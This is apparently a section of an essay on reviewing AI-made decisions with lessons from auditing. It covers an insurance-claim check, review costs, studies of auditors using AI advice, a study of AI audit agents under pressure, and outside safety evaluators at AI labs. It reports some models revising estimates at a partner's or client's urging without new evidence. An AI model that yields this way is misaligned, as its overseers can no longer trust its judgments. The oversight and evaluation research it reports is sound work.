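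### Reviewing the water-damage claim

Before reading the rationale for the rotten floor claim, the overseer reads the policy and the claim file and writes a provisional decision: "Refuse, because the pipe leaked for months." If she read the rationale first, its sentence about discovering the damage suddenly could easily steer her towards approval.

Next she lists the facts the rule turns on:

- Which version of the policy was in force?
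- Did the damage itself happen suddenly?
- Was it accidental?
- Did the leak continue for 14 days or more?

The date of discovery isn't on the list because neither the clause nor the exclusion depends on it. When she later opens the rationale, she can see that the only date in it doesn't answer any of her questions.

She then checks each fact at its source. The insurer's records give the policy version, and the plumber's report describes mineral deposits that take months to form. A summary or quotation in the rationale doesn't count as a source. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of how New York's courts regulate AI, argues that an output gives no sign of what it leaves out, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. That is true of a reviewer who reads only the output. The overseer here does redo some of the work, but only the part that the rule makes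 decisive, which is far less than investigating the whole claim. She can still miss anything her list doesn't cover, such as an exclusion in an appendix.

After reading the AI's rationale, the reviewer writes the best case against the decision she is about to make. She is inclined to refuse the insurance claim, so she argues for the customer. The leak was behind a dishwasher, where ordinary upkeep wouldn't have revealed it, and the exclusion exists largely to discourage neglect. The damage still wasn't sudden, so the policy's wording supports a refusal, but her argument is a good reason to refer the claim to someone who can grant exceptions. If she were about to approve the claim, she would write the case for refusing it. Arguing the opposite case, or counterexplaining, weakens whatever view a person holds, so it makes sense to aim it at the decision that will take effect.

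The last step is to test the system. The insurer submits a claim for a burst pipe that leaked while the owner was abroad, then resubmits it with only the length of the leak changed, from 13 days to 15. A system that applies the exclusion should approve the first version and refuse the second. A model's answers can vary between runs, so the insurer should run each version several times. If the system approves the 13-day leak in all ten runs and the 15-day leak in nine of ten, the exclusion has almost no influence on its decisions. The insurer should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the customer's name, and check that the decision stays the same.

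This step assesses the system rather than the customer's claim, so it makes more sense to run it on a regular sample than on every claim.

### What catching more errors costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that the system makes 1,000 decisions and 30 are wrong. A quick reading of the rationale takes two minutes per decision, catches 40 percent of the errors and rejects 2 percent of the right decisions. A full review takes 12 minutes per decision, catches 80 percent of the errors and rejects 6 percent of the right decisions. The insurer could also save the full review for the 200 riskiest decisions, which might contain 20 of the 30 errors if it chose them well.

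| Approach | Errors caught, of 30 | Right decisions rejected, of 970 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reading of everything | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Full review of 200, quick reading of the rest | 20 | 27 | 67 |
| Full review of everything | 24 | 58 | 200 |

Fully reviewing everything catches twice as many errors as quick reading but rejects three times as many correct decisions. About seven in ten of its rejections would be mistaken, so whoever handles the rejected claims has to examine them again rather than simply reverse the system's decision.

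The value of the extra checking depends on the cost of an error. Suppose an hour of review costs $60 and sorting out a wrongly rejected decision costs $100. Moving from quick reading to the selective approach catches eight more errors for about $2,700, or $340 each. Fully reviewing everything catches only four more, at about $2,800 each. An insurer paying claims of $14,000 should probably review everything fully, while a retailer handling $200 refunds should settle for quick reading.

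The selective approach also depends on the insurer's ability to identify risky decisions. If it chose 200 at random, they would contain about six errors, and the total caught would fall from 20 to about 14. The system's own confidence may be a poor guide, as it was in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

### Auditors who use AI advice

Some experiments connect the two fields by having people in accounting work with AI. One concern is that they will accept advice because it comes with reasons. In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) studied a financial reporting dilemma. People followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation, but tended to discount advice without one and sometimes reacted against it. This could be sensible, since people can check an explanation, but a reporting dilemma has no agreed right answer, so we can't tell whether the advice they followed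 was good.

Auditors may also reject AI advice for reasons mostly unrelated to its quality. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) published an article by researchers who studied how highly experienced auditors use AI-supported advice from specialists. It cites a survey in which 88 percent of auditors thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgment. The researchers had expected auditors to doubt the algorithms or object to their opacity, but came to see AI as a threat to auditors' professional identity.

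Gies College of Business (2026) describes an experiment in which some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills. The researchers wanted to know whether this would make auditors more open to information from AI. In Nolder and Kadous's terms, an auditor who feels threatened has a skeptical attitude but not necessarily a skeptical mindset. Making that auditor feel secure may remove a bad reason for rejecting advice without giving the auditor grounds to accept it. A useful follow-up would give auditors both sound and faulty advice and count how often they accepted each.

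AI evidence can influence the client too. In an experiment reported by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers received an auditor's recommendation about a patent's value. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a figure nearly 20 percent closer to the recommendation when the audit evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person, a difference of about $1.05 million. If the recommendation is sound, this helps the auditor get the accounts corrected. If it is wrong, the auditor may lose a useful objection from the client.

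Automation might also make auditors care less about the work that remains. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that automating tasks with generative AI will reduce auditors' autonomous motivation and, with it, the quality of their later judgments. They propose two experiments to test this, but there are no results yet. The prediction is plausible because the experiments by Zhou and Kadous suggest that intrinsic motivation helps auditors resist biased conclusions.

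### AI agents under pressure in an audit

An AI agent can also do the audit work itself while people pressure it. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine models in this role. Each assisted a fictional senior auditor by estimating what a manufacturer should have recorded for items such as customers' unpaid debts. The company had set aside $850,000 for debts it might not collect, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management attributed half of the $1.1 million gap to each of two customers who had signed payment plans, but supplied documents for only one. The evidence therefore supported setting aside $1.4 million.

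The models reached the supported figure in 371 of 432 first attempts across six such cases. Wang then continued each attempt 15 separate times, using a different follow-up message each time. A model can restart from the same point for every message, whereas human participants would remember the earlier ones. In the basic versions, the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague or the client's finance chief called the estimate too high or too low without offering new evidence. Another message only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate.

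When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, the models lowered it in only two of 371 trials. The six models from OpenAI and Anthropic also rarely lowered their estimates for the partner or the colleague, doing so in 10 of 538 trials. But two smaller open-weight models usually lowered theirs for the partner, Gemma 4 31B in all 38 of its trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48.

Management's original explanation misled the models more than the finance chief's complaint did. In 36 of the 432 first attempts, the models accepted management's figure and the undocumented half of its explanation. The pressure results exclude those attempts, so they don't show how management could influence a model that had already accepted its explanation.

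Requests for a higher, more cautious figure had more effect. The OpenAI and Anthropic models raised their estimates in 25 percent of trials when the partner asked and 19 percent when the colleague asked, compared with 4 percent after the neutral message. When the partner asked, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate in 2 percent of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50 percent. The evidence was the same, so these higher estimates were also errors, much like the cautious misreadings in Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment.

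Wang also had the finance chief mention that the client would soon be hiring and that the senior auditor would have a good chance of getting a job. The models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the finance chief made an irrelevant remark about an office move. The models differed more from one another when the partner hinted at a promotion. The three OpenAI models escalated in 72 percent of those trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Wang suggests that the models behave alike where professional rules are explicit and differ where the rules leave room for judgment.

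Human auditors have often given in to similar pressure. In an earlier experiment by Lord and DeZoort, staff auditors were willing to sign off on a higher balance for a misstated account after a partner's instruction. But Wang's messages were milder than that instruction, and the case files laid out the evidence item by item, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI agents are more independent than people, particularly in a messy audit with a determined client.

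An overseer who returns a decision with "I disagree, please reconsider" may get a different answer even though the facts are the same, and could mistake it for confirmation that the objection was right. Pointing to specific evidence, such as the plumber's report in the experiment, is safer. An organization can also test a system by telling one copy that its estimate is too high and another that its estimate is too low. If the model revises its estimate in both directions, as Qwen did for the partner, it is responding to the person and not to the evidence.

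### Outside assessors at AI companies

Independence also matters when outside organizations assess an AI company's safety work. Audit clients choose and pay their auditors, but Sarbanes-Oxley and PCAOB inspections limit the relationship. Assessors of AI companies work mostly under terms they have agreed with the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the publication terms, under which Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and information about its models' architecture.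 METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

METR's first reports after that announcement came from an assessment that had begun in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's redaction rights went beyond the narrow categories in the October statement and covered any non-public information, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR still publicly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

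But readers can't check much of the reasoning. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for estimating how fast the company's models were improving. A UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, and White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on December 4 to supply the missing material. White described it as commercially sensitive and likely to help other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

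OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. They receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that pledge.

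Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

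Refusing payment removes one pressure but leaves others. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, and an assessor that hopes for more access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too many social ties to AI companies to meet the standard of independence that accountants face, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The concern about ties is reasonable, given Koch and Salterio's finding that auditors proposed smaller corrections for clients they felt close to. Months of sharing an office could create the same closeness. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that it hasn't lost all its independence, but we can't tell from one public disagreement how many others it kept private.

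Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, much as an auditor reports to an audit committee, so someone other than the managers under review will see the evidence. Outsiders have no assurance that they will see it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. The money could pay for much better assessments, but rules on auditor independence exist to limit ties like this shared investment.

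### Is auditing the right model?

An audit needs a claim to test, and AI companies may not provide one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardized safety claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to address the first problem by having evaluators verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. In Apollo's work at OpenAI, these include the claim that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their controls. Precise claims help, but the measurement problem remains, so Cotra's objection still applies to audits of whole companies. It applies much less to reviewing an output that cites a policy,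 because the policy states what has to be true.

A broader objection is that overseers shouldn't copy a profession that hasn't solved its own problem. Decades of audit research have produced few remedies with repeated support, and even those may make auditors doubt correct figures. That research mainly concerns managers with something to gain, who are often absent from AI review. An organization can also test an AI system on thousands of cases before relying on it, which isn't possible with a finance director. On this view, organizations should measure how often the system is wrong instead of training people to doubt its rationales. Williams makes a related complaint that the rules in New York's courts tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, without adequate evidence on how often the tools fail or how easily reviewers notice. He argues that the courts have substituted process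 for evidence, and counterexplanations and second reviews would add more process.

Measurement should come first, as the objection says, but it can't replace review. An error rate of 3 percent helps the insurer decide how much to spend on checking, but it doesn't identify the 30 wrong decisions in this month's 1,000. People also have to establish the right answers to measure the rate, and a persuasive rationale can mislead them too. The most useful audit findings apply even without a dishonest manager. In Mauldin and Wolfe's experiment, the engineers' cost reports were wrong because of inexperience, and a third of the auditors still relied on them. An insurer can use both measurement and the audit findings by trying each step of the water-damage review on claims with known answers, then counting the errors its overseers catch and the right decisions they overturn.
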